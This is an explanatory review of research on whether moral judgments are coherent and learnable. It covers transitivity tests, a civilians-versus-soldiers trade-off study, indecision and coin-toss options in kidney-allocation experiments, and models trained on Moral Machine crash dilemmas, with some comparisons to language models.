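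A bigger problem is that a judge with no moral view could pass. Someone who tosses a coin for every comparison will choose each option half the time, which just satisfies the weak utility model. The random utility model fits too, because a judge who was equally likely to follow any of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles would produce the same percentages. Only the high-certainty model would fail. Coin-tossers would therefore produce the same passes and failures as the 28 participants, apart from sampling error.

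The participants were probably not answering at random. Wasson and colleagues report that most of them ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. But this ranking may partly reflect the examples, because the physical-care violations had higher severity ratings than the loyalty violations in every set of descriptions. A participant may think killing cats is worse than an ambassador's joke without thinking that physical care generally matters more than loyalty.

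### What averages can hide

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objects to tests that use only the percentage of times a judge chooses each option. Suppose a judge's answers form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A on half the days, and the reverse cycle on the other half. The judge is intransitive every day, but chooses each option in each pair 50 percent of the time, so both the weak utility and random utility models fit. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a judge with a fixed ranking can fail the triangle inequality by making more errors on one pair than on the others, as the last row of the table showed.

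Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, argues for a method that examines whole patterns of answers. The judge makes each comparison twice in a session. The researcher assumes that the judge's real preferences don't change within a session, so if the two answers differ, one must be an error. The researcher can then estimate a separate error rate for each comparison. Differences between sessions, however, may be changes of preference.

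A repeated cycle is much stronger evidence of cyclic preferences than a single one. A judge who ranks A above B above C and errs 10 percent of the time has about a 0.7 percent chance of producing the same cycle twice in a session. A judge whose preferences really form that cycle, and who errs equally often, has a 53 percent chance (0.9⁶). However, if judges remember a mistaken answer and repeat it, the mistake will look like a real preference.

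Averaging across different cases can also make incoherent choices look coherent. Wasson and colleagues tested five language models on six sets of descriptions, each in two orders. They read the probability of each answer directly from the language model instead of estimating it from repetitions. Of the 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted the weak utility model, 13 fitted the random utility model and 8 fitted the high-certainty model. But when they averaged each language model's 12 sets, four of the five averages fitted both the weak utility and random utility models. One of those four came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had failed the random utility test on every individual set.

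If two sets of choices each come from a mixture of transitive rankings, so does their average, because combining the mixtures gives another such mixture. But two intransitive sets can also have a transitive average, as Birnbaum's objection illustrates. Averaging can therefore turn a failure on the random utility test into a pass, but never the reverse. Wasson and colleagues cite the human experiment as an example of research that pools answers across items, conditions or blocks, so its support for the random utility model may be weaker than it looks. But their results don't show that people are more coherent than language models. A small violation counts against a language model whose exact probabilities are known, while a test on human answers has to allow for sampling error. They also tested the language models without letting them reason before answering.

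Economists have found better evidence of real intransitivity in nonmoral choices. They combined repeated choices with response times to identify cycles that no model of transitive preferences and noisy answers could explain. These cycles made up a substantial share of the transitivity violations in two datasets. There is no obvious reason to expect people to be more coherent about morality, though they could be.

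The moral experiment also gave people little opportunity to choose intransitively. Nobody has a theory of why loyalty, fairness and sanctity should form a cycle. A harder test would use comparisons likely to produce one, such as Dietrich and List's between preventing slight impairments, preventing considerable ones and curing a terminal illness. Economists studying gambles have gone further by first measuring each person's preferences, then choosing the comparisons most likely to make that person choose intransitively.

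*Intransitivity Is Invisible*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that we should treat any apparent cycle in our moral intuitions as an error, even if moral truth contains many cycles, because our intuitions are too unreliable to tell the real cycles from the mistaken ones. This is reasonable when someone reports a cycle once. It is less convincing if the same person keeps reaffirming all three judgments, because random errors would rarely repeat that way and the cycle would then be part of the person's view.

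### Trading civilians for soldiers

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) tested coherence with a dilemma that allows compromises. Country A is certain to win a long war against country B. If A fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die. If it bombs B's population and kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender immediately and almost no soldiers will die. A can also choose something in between, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills. Participants chose the combination of deaths that felt morally right.

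The 1,745 participants, all American adults, judged 21 scenarios with different numbers of people at risk. They judged the set once with civilians who opposed the war and soldiers who were conscripts, and once with either civilians who supported the war or soldiers who had volunteered. Most scenarios allowed at least one compromise, and 71 percent of participants chose a compromise at least once.

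Guzmán and colleagues used the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference to check whether each person's choices fitted one ranking. Choosing an option reveals that the person judges it at least as right as everything else on offer, and more right than anything that saves fewer people of one kind and no more of the other. If these comparisons, linked across scenarios, show that x is at least as right as y, then any choice that reveals y to be more right than x violates the axiom.

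Two of the scenarios illustrate a violation. Suppose a judge would kill 3 million civilians to save 6 million soldiers in one scenario, but would not kill 2 million to save 7 million in another. The rejected trade kills fewer civilians and saves more soldiers than the accepted one, so no ranking that values both kinds of life fits both answers. Longer chains of choices can produce less obvious violations, and a participant could commit up to 152 violations in total over the 21 scenarios.

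For the version in which nobody wanted the war, Guzmán and colleagues compared the participants with simulated judges:

| Judges | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Random choosers | About 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated judges who match the average response to each scenario | About 0% | 5% | 45 |
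| Consistent judges with one random mistake | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The figure of 71 percent somewhat overstates the evidence for coherence. About three in ten participants always killed as many civilians as possible or always killed none, and neither pattern can violate the axiom. The result for participants who compromised is more informative, and it is still far better than chance.

People also changed their answers sensibly when the facts changed. They saved more soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, and fewer when the soldiers had volunteered. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the average answers, which is roughly

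rightness = √(w × civilians spared) + √((1 − w) × soldiers saved)

Here w, the weight on civilians, was 0.61 when nobody wanted the war, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians supported the war. In the scenario with 4 million civilians and 6 million soldiers, the formula favours sparing about 2 million civilians and saving 2.9 million soldiers when nobody wanted the war. When the soldiers had volunteered, it favours sparing about 2.9 million civilians and saving 1.6 million soldiers.

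Guzmán and colleagues conclude that natural selection has given people a moral trade-off system. They think it weighs the conflicting values, builds a temporary ranking of the possible solutions and picks the best one, without conscious reasoning. They argue that a participant who tried to stay consistent by reasoning might have to keep track of 435 comparisons, which would be impossible. They also say that no inflexible rule could produce compromises that satisfy the axiom.

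But a simple rule can do so. Someone who always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers chooses the option that maximises civilians spared multiplied by soldiers saved. Apart from rounding, this person will satisfy the axiom without remembering earlier answers or weighing anything. The average participant didn't follow this rule, since the share of soldiers saved depended on how many civilians had to die for each soldier saved, but some individuals may have. The results are good evidence that people choose as if they had a ranking, but much weaker evidence about how their minds produce it or whether it evolved for this purpose.

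The session lasted about 15 minutes, so the results don't show whether people would use the same ranking a week later. If the rankings are temporary, as Guzmán and colleagues propose, a person could judge coherently in every session and still weigh the two kinds of life differently each time.

### Predicting choices from personal values

In 2016, the psychologists Cohen and Ahn proposed that people facing a sacrificial dilemma try to save whatever they personally value more. They estimated how much participants valued each of 104 people and things, and used these values to predict which of two a participant would save and how quickly. In their theory, people perceive values with some noise, so each person or thing has a range of possible values. The more two ranges overlap, the slower and less predictable the choice. The overlap accounted for over 90 percent of the variation in choices and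 response times.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one option's value varies around 10 and another's around 8, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If the two vary independently, the first will be higher on 76 percent of occasions. If the second averaged 4 instead, the figure would be 98 percent. On this account, two options of similar value are enough to cause hesitation, without the conflict between reason and emotion that some psychologists have thought necessary.

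These experiments test coherence by using values measured in one task to predict answers in another, rather than by searching for cycles. The success of these predictions is impressive, given that Landy and colleagues found that moral rankings can reverse between tasks. However, the values may describe what people have in common better than how one judge differs from others. In later work on the theory, values collected from Americans also predicted the choices and response times of British and Chinese participants.

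Cohen, Cromley and Freda (2021), in *Psychological value theory*, extended the approach to economic goods and concluded that people choose between goods by the same process they use to choose between lives. They also found that the perceived value of a group depended heavily on who its members were but hardly on their number. In the war dilemma, by contrast, the numbers clearly mattered. The difference may arise because every option in that dilemma consisted of two numbers, while a description of particular people draws attention to who they are.

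### What a learner gains from a ranking

A learner who knows that a judge has a fixed ranking can predict the results of comparisons the judge has not yet made. There are 2,097,152 possible patterns of answers to the 21 comparisons between seven principles, but only 5,040, or 0.24 percent, are transitive. If the judge makes no errors, the learner can build the ranking one principle at a time, comparing each new principle with the middle of the list so far, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This takes at most 14 comparisons. With more options, the learner needs a smaller share of the possible comparisons, and for 50 patients, 237 are enough to predict all 1,225.

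Most of this advantage disappears if the judge's ranking varies. Each answer is then evidence about the ranking the judge used for that question, which may have changed by the next one. If all rankings are equally likely each time, no model can predict more than half the answers, even though the judge is never intransitive.

Transitivity also doesn't justify the models researchers usually fit. The judge in the second row of the table of percentages could have either a fixed or a varying ranking, but a Bradley–Terry model that matched the first two percentages would predict 90 percent for A over C instead of 60. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven language models choose whom to sacrifice in car crashes and make three other kinds of comparison. In nearly every case, they found mismatches of this kind, which a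 fixed score for each option plus independent noise could not explain. A mixture of several Bradley–Terry models often predicted held-out choices better than a single one did. Researchers could use the same method to look for several rankings in one person's answers, though they would need a great many answers.

Even a perfectly stable ranking won't help with new cases if it depends on something that nobody recorded, such as the patients' surnames.

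Conversely, an intransitive judge can be easy to learn from. Suppose a judge gives the kidney to whichever patient is ahead on more of these features:

| | Years gained | Years waiting | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Patient B | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Patient C | 5 | 6 | 1 |

A beats B on years gained and waiting time, B beats C on years gained and dependents, and C beats A on waiting time and dependents. No weighted sum of the features can reproduce all three choices, but a learner that considered rules of this kind could find the one the judge uses and predict every new comparison. It still couldn't use the judge's answers to decide which of the three should get the only kidney, because the judge would prefer one of the other two to whichever patient it chose.

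## Interviews and measures of ambivalence and indecision

A judge allocating one kidney may not want to choose between two patients, but most experiments accept only "A" or "B" as an answer. Suppose patient A would gain 10 years of life and has a child, while patient B would gain 20 years and has no dependents. A judge who answers "A" may be in any of four states. They may be indifferent, because they think the two claims are equally good. They may be torn, because the child and the extra ten years both seem very important. They may be uncertain about the facts, such as the child's age, or about values, such as whether being a parent should count at all. Or they may think neither answer is right, because nobody should rank patients this way.

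### Four judges who each choose A half the time

Suppose one judge in each state sees this case 20 times, hidden among others. The indifferent judge is content with either result and clicks at random. The torn judge picks A whenever the child comes to mind first, which happens half the time. The uncertain judge would pick A if the child were young and B if the child had grown up, but the description doesn't mention the child's age, so this judge guesses "young" half the time. The objecting judge wants the hospital to hold a lottery, and so always clicks on the left-hand patient, who is A half the time.

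All four will pick A about 10 times out of 20. Their response stability will be about the same, and a Bradley–Terry model that matches their answers will give the two patients equal scores. Repeating the case a thousand times wouldn't separate the judges, but changing it could. The table shows how often, in percent, each judge would pick A:

| Judge | Case as described | A would gain one more year | Judge learns that A's child is six | A is ahead on every feature |
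|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Torn | 50 | About 50 | About 50 | 100 |
| Uncertain | 50 | About 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Objecting | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If one option gains an extra year, the indifferent judge will choose it but the torn judge will still be torn, as in the small-improvement argument. Learning the child's age settles the choice only for the judge who had been guessing it. The judge who objects keeps clicking on the left, whatever the patients are like.

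Real judges won't fit the table neatly. Someone can be both torn and uncertain, and someone who objects to choosing might still help a patient with an overwhelmingly stronger claim. But the differences affect what a learner should do with the answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, distinguish response noise, which is greatest when two options are close in value, from preference noise, in which the judge's weights themselves vary. Response noise describes the indifferent judge, and preference noise describes the torn judge, who sometimes cares most about the child and sometimes about the years. Neither kind of noise describes the uncertain judge, who needs a fact, or the objecting judge, whose answers have nothing to do with the patients.

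### What twenty people said about their choices

A researcher can also ask people why they chose as they did. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public online. They asked participants to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that was writing rules for allocating kidneys. Participants first discussed which features should count and then explained their choices in three comparisons. The first comparison differed for each person and involved a trade-off between two features that the person had called relevant. The other two came from the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, where participants had often changed their answers to these comparisons. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

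People who used the same feature often had different reasons. Some considered years on the waiting list because they took a long wait as a sign of urgency, some because it meant years of suffering on dialysis, and others because they thought it fair to serve people in order. These reasons favor the same patients in most cases, but not all. One participant valued waiting time, yet thought that someone who had just joined the list with a year to live should come before someone who had waited ten years and needed the kidney less.

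Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise gave a feature uneven weight. For example, one considered only whether a patient had dependents, reasoning that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two. A model that uses only the difference between two patients can't represent this view. Others ignored small differences, such as two years in waiting time, or gave a feature more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

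When a choice was hard, some participants decided by a single feature. In the third comparison, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years, and patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant described feeling indecisive and chose B for the extra years. Another thought that the advantages and disadvantages cancelled out, and chose A because A had waited longer. Other participants gave each patient points. One gave three points to a patient who had more dependents, more years to gain and a normal weight, and two to a patient who had waited longer and could work more.

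One participant's rule was to compare years of life first and to look at dependents only if the years were close. This rule can produce a cycle. Suppose "close" means less than five years apart, and three patients would gain 10, 14 and 18 years and have two, one and no dependents respectively. The patient with 10 years beats the one with 14 on dependents, and the patient with 14 beats the one with 18 in the same way. But the patient with 18 years beats the one with 10, because a gap of eight years isn't close. The interviews didn't test whether the participant would accept all three verdicts or change the rule.

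Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about a feature while explaining their views. One said that working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of how good a patient's life would be after the transplant. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some of these said they needed more information, which might change their decision. Another participant chose A in the third comparison because ten more years could let a parent see a child grow up. A survey would have recorded this choice but not what the participant added: "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

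Enough choices could reveal some of this. A researcher who suspected that someone considers only whether there are dependents, and not how many, could test this by varying the number. But the researcher would have to think of this possibility first, whereas the interview participant mentioned it without being asked. Choices are much worse at showing why a feature matters to someone, or whether they had a reason for changing an answer. Keswani and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their experiment with 404 judges, and called for data about people's reasons as well as their choices.

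In interviews, people may misreport their own reasons. Someone may choose a patient out of vague sympathy and then justify the choice with a respectable principle. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't detect considerations that participants left out. When they showed participants five descriptions of ways of deciding, many said they assigned weights to the features, but nobody could give precise weights. Participants also often confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

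Interviewing can also change the views it is supposed to record. The participants who changed their minds did so while giving reasons to an interviewer, and might not have done so otherwise. That may be useful for learning people's considered views, but it is a problem for predicting what they will click on next. With only three comparisons per person, the researchers couldn't check whether the rules people described would predict their later choices. The sample of twenty people was also too small to show how common these ways of thinking are, though it was enough to show that they exist.

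At the end, the interviewers asked whether AI could help doctors allocate kidneys. Thirteen participants thought it could be useful, and 17 advised caution and substantial human oversight. One participant liked the idea that a computer could do the "cold math", so that nobody would have to feel guilty. Some hoped a computer would be free of human bias, while others feared it would lack empathy. One participant worried that a computer's priorities would differ from their own because it wouldn't think as they did.

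### Letting people toss a coin

A simpler way to detect indecision is to add a third answer. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups the same 15 comparisons between kidney patients, described by age, drinking and number of dependents. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient. The 62 in the other could also choose to "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30 percent.

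If people tossed a coin only when they were indifferent, a researcher could reconstruct the forced choices by counting each coin toss as half a vote for each patient. That gives the more popular patient 77.3 percent of the votes, but the group that had to choose gave this patient 83.4 percent. Leaving out the coin tosses doesn't work either, since it gives 88.7 percent. If the groups were otherwise alike, people who would have tossed a coin must have picked the more popular patient about 71 percent of the time when they had to choose. Many of them therefore leaned towards one patient but preferred not to act on it. (McElfresh and colleagues found that both differences were statistically significant, but their test seems to have treated each person's 15 answers as independent, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence.)

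Forced choices could mislead a learner. In one example, two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most preferred to toss a coin when they could. Someone who saw only the forced choices would conclude that one drink a week is enough to decide who gets a kidney.

In a larger experiment, McElfresh and colleagues tested five explanations of why people toss a coin. Each explanation gives a score to choosing A, choosing B and tossing the coin, and turns the scores into probabilities:

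P(coin) = e^(S₀) / (e^(S₀) + e^(S_A) + e^(S_B))

Here S₀ is the score for the coin, and S_A and S_B are the scores for the two patients. In a model where people toss a coin when the patients are nearly equal, S_A is the value of A's claim minus the value of B's, S_B is the reverse, and S₀ is a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1 and a difference of 0.5 in A's favour, the judge tosses the coin about 55 percent of the time. With a difference of 3, this falls to 12 percent.

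The researchers fitted each explanation to 20 of a person's answers and tested it on another 20. They left out 26 people who never tossed the coin. The table shows for how many of the remaining 106 people each explanation predicted the test answers best:

| The judge tosses a coin when … | People |
|---|---|
| the patients' claims are nearly equal | 29 |
| both patients have strong claims | 22 |
| one claim is much stronger than the other | 11 |
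| neither patient has a strong claim | 8 |
| neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 |

For 30 others, a neural network did best, and for the remaining six, either a standard choice model or random guessing did. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that different people are indecisive for different reasons. That is plausible, but 20 answers are few, and the explanations were about equally accurate. For the typical person, the best of the five gave the actual answer a probability of about 44 percent and the worst gave it 39 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three answers. With another 20 answers, a different explanation might well have done best for many people.

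The zero in the last row counts against a particular formula for conflict, which scores each patient only by the feature on which that patient does worst. If A is much younger and drinks much less than B but has one fewer dependent, A gets a low score, although few people would find the choice hard. A better account of conflict might do well, so the result doesn't rule out that conflict makes people indecisive. People who toss a coin when both patients have strong claims may also be torn, since they would have to turn away someone who deserves a kidney.

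None of the five explanations covers a judge who lacks information or objects to choosing. Someone who opts for a coin toss because they think every patient should have an equal chance isn't undecided, and someone who doesn't want to "play God" may still know which patient has the stronger claim. Separate options for "their claims are equal", "I'm torn", "I need to know more" and "nobody should decide this way" would distinguish these four states better than a coin toss does.

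### People and language models

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested several such wordings, but only on language models. They gave the models the option to flip a coin, or replaced that option with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The models rarely chose any of these. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin flip most often, but still much less often than people did. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

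When there was no third option, people chose the less popular patient in 17.3 percent of their answers, and the models did so in 0.2 to 6.2 percent. The human figure pools answers from many people, who may disagree with one another, whereas each model's figure comes from asking that model 60 times. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison because a hospital that used a model would ask the same one repeatedly. This is a good reason to worry that such a hospital would overlook reasonable disagreement, but it doesn't show that any one person is less decisive than a model. The coin tosses are better evidence that individuals are less decisive, because each one came from a person who preferred not to choose.

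Dickerson and colleagues also trained four smaller language models on 30 answers from each of the 132 people in McElfresh and colleagues' larger experiment, then tested them on each person's other 10. When tossing a coin was an option, training raised the models' accuracy from 41–46 percent to 56–66 percent. The models also began to toss the coin, but more than 60 percent of their tosses were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75 percent of the tosses that people made.

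This isn't much better than choosing at random when to toss a coin. People tossed a coin in about 30 percent of cases in McElfresh and colleagues' first experiment, so about 70 percent of a random model's tosses would be in cases where the person didn't toss one. Some of the failure was probably unavoidable, since the models received descriptions of the patients but apparently not of the person answering.

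### Response times, confidence and mouse movements

Researchers can also look for signs of conflict in how people answer, and response time is the easiest to record. In the kidney experiments, slow answers tended to go with unstable ones. But a slow answer can also come from a careful or distracted reader, and it doesn't show whether the judge was torn or trying to guess a missing fact. A judge who objects and always clicks on the left may answer very quickly. Response times may also fail to distinguish people who decide on different grounds. In *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?*, a study of how people divide resources, utilitarian choices took 2.12 seconds on average and other choices took 1.91, and the statistical analysis found no meaningful difference.

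Confidence ratings depend on what judges are asked to rate. A torn judge may be certain that both patients have strong claims but have no confidence in the choice between them, and an objecting judge may be completely confident that both answers are wrong. Rating each patient's claim separately helps distinguish a judge who has strong reasons on both sides (9 out of 10 for both) from one who does not (2 for both).

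Mouse movements can reveal conflict during the choice itself. The cursor starts at the bottom centre of the screen, and the two options are at the top left and top right. If someone moves straight to one option, the other probably had little pull, whereas a path that bends towards the other option suggests that the person was drawn to it. Studies of non-moral tasks have found that these paths can reveal small effects that response times miss, according to *How flexible is cognitive control?*

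In *Distinct Patterns of Cognitive Conflict Dynamics in Promise Keepers and Promise Breakers*, participants could keep a promise or break it for money. Those who sometimes broke their promises showed strong conflict even when they kept them, while those who always kept them moved the cursor fairly directly to that option. The recorded choice, "kept the promise", was the same in both cases. However, the conflict was between a promise and money, so a cursor that drifts towards the money may show temptation without doubt about what is right. Someone torn between two patients might move the cursor in the same way because they doubt which choice is right.

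Researchers have rarely used mouse-tracking to study moral judgment. *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments* points out that long moral scenarios don't suit the method, because people need time to read. The study adapted the method and reproduced known effects of intentions and outcomes on moral judgments, but it describes its tracking results as exploratory. A comparison of two kidney patients on five features is short enough to try, although some cursor movements might only show which feature the person was reading.

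### Whether ambivalence can be the right response

All these methods are meant to detect ambivalence, but they don't show whether it is a fault in the judge. Some philosophers think it can be the correct response to a real dilemma. Bernard Williams argued in the 1960s that when two obligations conflict, the one a person doesn't act on may keep its force, so regret is appropriate even after the best available choice. By this argument, B's extra ten years still matter in the kidney case even though A has a child. If a judgment should reflect the strength of the reasons on each side, someone who feels pulled both ways has understood the case better than someone who feels nothing for the patient who doesn't get the kidney.

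On this view, a learner that receives only the label "A" misses moral information. A judge might pick A over B in one case because B would gain almost nothing from a transplant, and in another only after an hour of anguish. Both decisions get the same label, even though the rejected patients' claims aren't equally strong. This matters if another kidney becomes available, or if the hospital has to explain its decision to the patient who missed out.

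The natural reply is that someone still has to decide. McElfresh and colleagues mention *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration camp guard forces Sophie to choose which of her two children he will kill, and will kill both if she refuses. However justified her ambivalence, refusing to choose would lead to a second child's death. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it left a kidney unused because both patients deserved it.

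The reply is right about what to do, but it doesn't justify discarding the ambivalence. A hospital can give the kidney to A and record that B's claim was nearly as strong. It can also decide by tossing a coin. McElfresh and colleagues note that many philosophers accept this when the options are equal in value, as for Sophie, and argue that it can also be acceptable when the options differ. Tossing a coin between unequal options is harder to defend. If one patient would gain 10 years and the other 20, it produces 15 years on average, five fewer than always choosing the patient who would gain 20. Someone who cares only about years of life would call this a waste, but someone who is torn may think the loss is reasonable because each patient gets a chance.

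Ambivalence isn't always worth preserving, though. A judge might hesitate to give a kidney to the patient with the stronger claim only because that patient is obese and the judge finds obesity distasteful. This hesitation reflects the judge's distaste and isn't evidence of what the patients deserve. Before a learner treats ambivalence as moral information, someone has to identify the considerations the judge is torn between and ask whether both deserve any weight.

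Dickerson and colleagues recommend that systems for such decisions let a model abstain and let people review the cases in which it does. This would help when the model lacks a fact that a doctor could find out, but it would help less with a real dilemma, because the case may be just as hard for the doctor to decide.

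## Models trained on large collections of moral judgments

To test whether moral judgments follow a pattern that can be learned, researchers can train a model on a large collection of them and check its predictions on cases it has not seen. If the model does better than it would by always giving the same answer, the judgments contain a pattern. Failure is harder to interpret, because the judges may contradict themselves or one another, the case descriptions may leave out something that mattered to the judges, or the model may be too simple to represent their rule.

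An accuracy figure therefore means little without the accuracy of the best constant answer and the noise ceiling. If the constant answer scores 60 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, a model that is right 75 percent of the time has made half of the possible improvement over the constant answer. If those figures are 50 and 76 percent, it has made nearly all of it.

### Forty million choices about crashing cars

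The Moral Machine was a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reports 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. In one scenario, the car can drive on and kill three elderly pedestrians crossing on a red light, or swerve and kill its three passengers, a child and two adults. Visitors tended to spare humans rather than animals, larger groups rather than smaller ones, and the young rather than the old.

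These preferences varied by country. Awad and colleagues found three major clusters, and the differences between countries correlated with their institutions and cultural traits. A model trained on everyone's answers together would average over these differences.

The sample was large but not representative. Inside Science pointed out that the participants were volunteers who could afford internet access, not a carefully selected sample. A map in PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians* shows that huge parts of Africa, South America, Asia and the Middle East did not take part. Forty million answers make the sampling error tiny, but they don't correct for any differences between visitors to the website and everyone else. The data also can't be used to measure much occasion noise, because the website combined characters and circumstances into millions of different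 dilemmas, so few visitors can have judged the same one twice.

### Estimating one person's weights from eight answers

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tried to predict individual visitors' choices from a single session of 13 scenarios. Their model converts the website's 20 kinds of character, along with facts such as who is crossing on a red light, into 18 more general features. A female doctor, for example, counts as female and as a doctor. The model gives each person a weight for every feature. It adds up the weighted features of those saved by swerving and subtracts the sum for those saved by staying on course. The difference determines the probability that the person chooses to swerve, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

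Thirteen answers are too few to estimate 18 weights with any precision. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that the members of a group, such as a country, have weights that vary around the group's average in a bell curve:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here wᵢ is the list of weights for person i and w_g is the group's average. Σ_g describes how much members' weights differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. If people who give priority to babies usually give priority to pregnant women too, a person's answer about a baby is evidence about both weights.

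Suppose, with invented figures, that the group's average weight for sparing the young is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. One member's own answers suggest a weight of −0.5, with a standard error of 1. The model averages the two figures in proportion to their precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation or standard error, so the estimate is (4 × 1 + 1 × −0.5) / 5 = 0.7. It predicts that this person will favour the young, although their own answers lean the other way. If more answers suggested the same weight but reduced the standard error to 0.2, the estimate would fall to −0.29, and the prediction would match the person's own answers. This method is sensible if an unusual answer is more likely to be a mistake than a real conviction, but the model will treat people with rare convictions much like everyone else until they have answered many questions.

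Kim and colleagues tested the model on groups of 4 to 128 people drawn from 10,000 visitors. They trained it on each person's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five. Its accuracy rose as the group grew. A version that estimated everyone separately did not improve, so the gain must have come from what people had in common. The model also did better than versions that gave everyone the same weights, which suggests that some disagreement between people was consistent enough across questions to predict. Kim and colleagues show the accuracies only in a graph, without a constant baseline or a noise ceiling, so it is unclear how much of the predictable variation the model captured.

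They also found that people answered more slowly when the model gave a probability close to 50 percent, as in the kidney experiments. But the assumption of a single bell curve may not hold, for example in a country divided into two camps. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* reports that when simulated Moral Machine participants did not fit this kind of model's assumptions, neural networks predicted their choices better than the model did.

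### Using a neural network to find missing features

Psychologists usually want to know which considerations matter to people, and a neural network that predicts well doesn't tell them. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used such a network to improve a simpler model that people can understand. They took 15,226,477 Moral Machine choices between two groups of pedestrians, trained each model on 80 percent of them and tested it on the rest:

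| Model | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0 |
| A value for each kind of character | 71.9 |
| Both together | 75.6 |
| Both, after four rounds of added features | 76.8 |
| Neural network | 76.8 |
| Upper bound | 80.4 |

The network received the same facts as the model in the third row but could combine them in any way. It was right 1.2 percentage points more often, which would be about 180,000 of the 15 million choices. This means the choices contained some predictable pattern that the simpler model did not capture.

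The obvious way to look for it is to examine the dilemmas in which the simple model's predictions are furthest from people's answers. With a very large data set, this mostly turns up noise. Write f(x) for the share of people in general who would make a given choice in dilemma x, y for the share who made it in the data, and g(x) for the simple model's prediction. If the noise has variance σ², then on average

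(y − g(x))² = (f(x) − g(x))² + σ²

Suppose 50 people judge each dilemma and 20 percent of the general population would choose to swerve. The share in the data will typically be off by about 6 percentage points. Among 10,000 such dilemmas, the largest error will probably exceed 20 points. If dilemmas are ranked by apparent model error, that one will come ahead of a dilemma where the model is really wrong by 15 points.

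Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model with the network's predictions instead of with the raw answers. A network learns from many similar dilemmas at once, so a chance result in one of them hardly affects its predictions. They call this method scientific regret minimization, because it penalises the simple model only for avoidable errors. The method works once the network's errors are smaller than the noise in the data. Researchers can't check this directly, so Agrawal and colleagues took the network's better predictions as a sign that they had enough data.

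The largest gap between the simple model's predictions and the raw answers illustrates the problem. A car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. Of the 649 people who judged this dilemma, 99.4 percent chose to kill the humans. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3 and 25.5 percent made that choice. The network predicted 16.8 percent, which is much more plausible.

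Agrawal and colleagues call this result noise, but it can't be ordinary sampling error. If the true share were 17 percent, 649 independent answers would almost never give a figure below 12 or above 22 percent. A fault in the website or one visitor submitting the same answer hundreds of times would explain it better. The method is useful in either case, but its success here shows that it can expose corrupted data, not that people waver in their judgments.

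The cases where the simple model's predictions differed most from the network's were more informative. In many of them, a human was crossing illegally in front of the car, and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. The simple model added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for crossing illegally, and the total outweighed the difference in value between the human and the animal. In one such dilemma, it predicted that 70 percent of people would kill the human. The network predicted 27 percent, and the actual figure was 30 percent. People apparently followed a further principle, that humans come before animals regardless of the traffic lights.

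Agrawal and colleagues added this principle and five others, such as a preference for the young over the old, then repeated the comparison. Later rounds added exceptions and combinations, such as a much weaker preference for humans over animals when the human was a criminal. All of these features could be worked out from the original list of characters, and with enough data the network did just as well without them. The descriptions of the dilemmas therefore already contained the necessary information, but the formula that combined it was incomplete.

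Researchers who rely on a network's predictions may repeat its mistakes, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of the effects in new, preregistered experiments. In the first, people chose between saving a dog and saving a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or another man. They saved the criminal less often in all 18 comparisons, by 11 to 28 percent. In the second, people were more lenient towards a child crossing illegally alone than towards one crossing illegally with an adult. Three of the four predicted differences appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons expected to show no difference showed none. The third experiment tested crossings without a signal, where people seemed to give women and athletes the benefit of the doubt more readily than men and large people. All eight of its predictions held.

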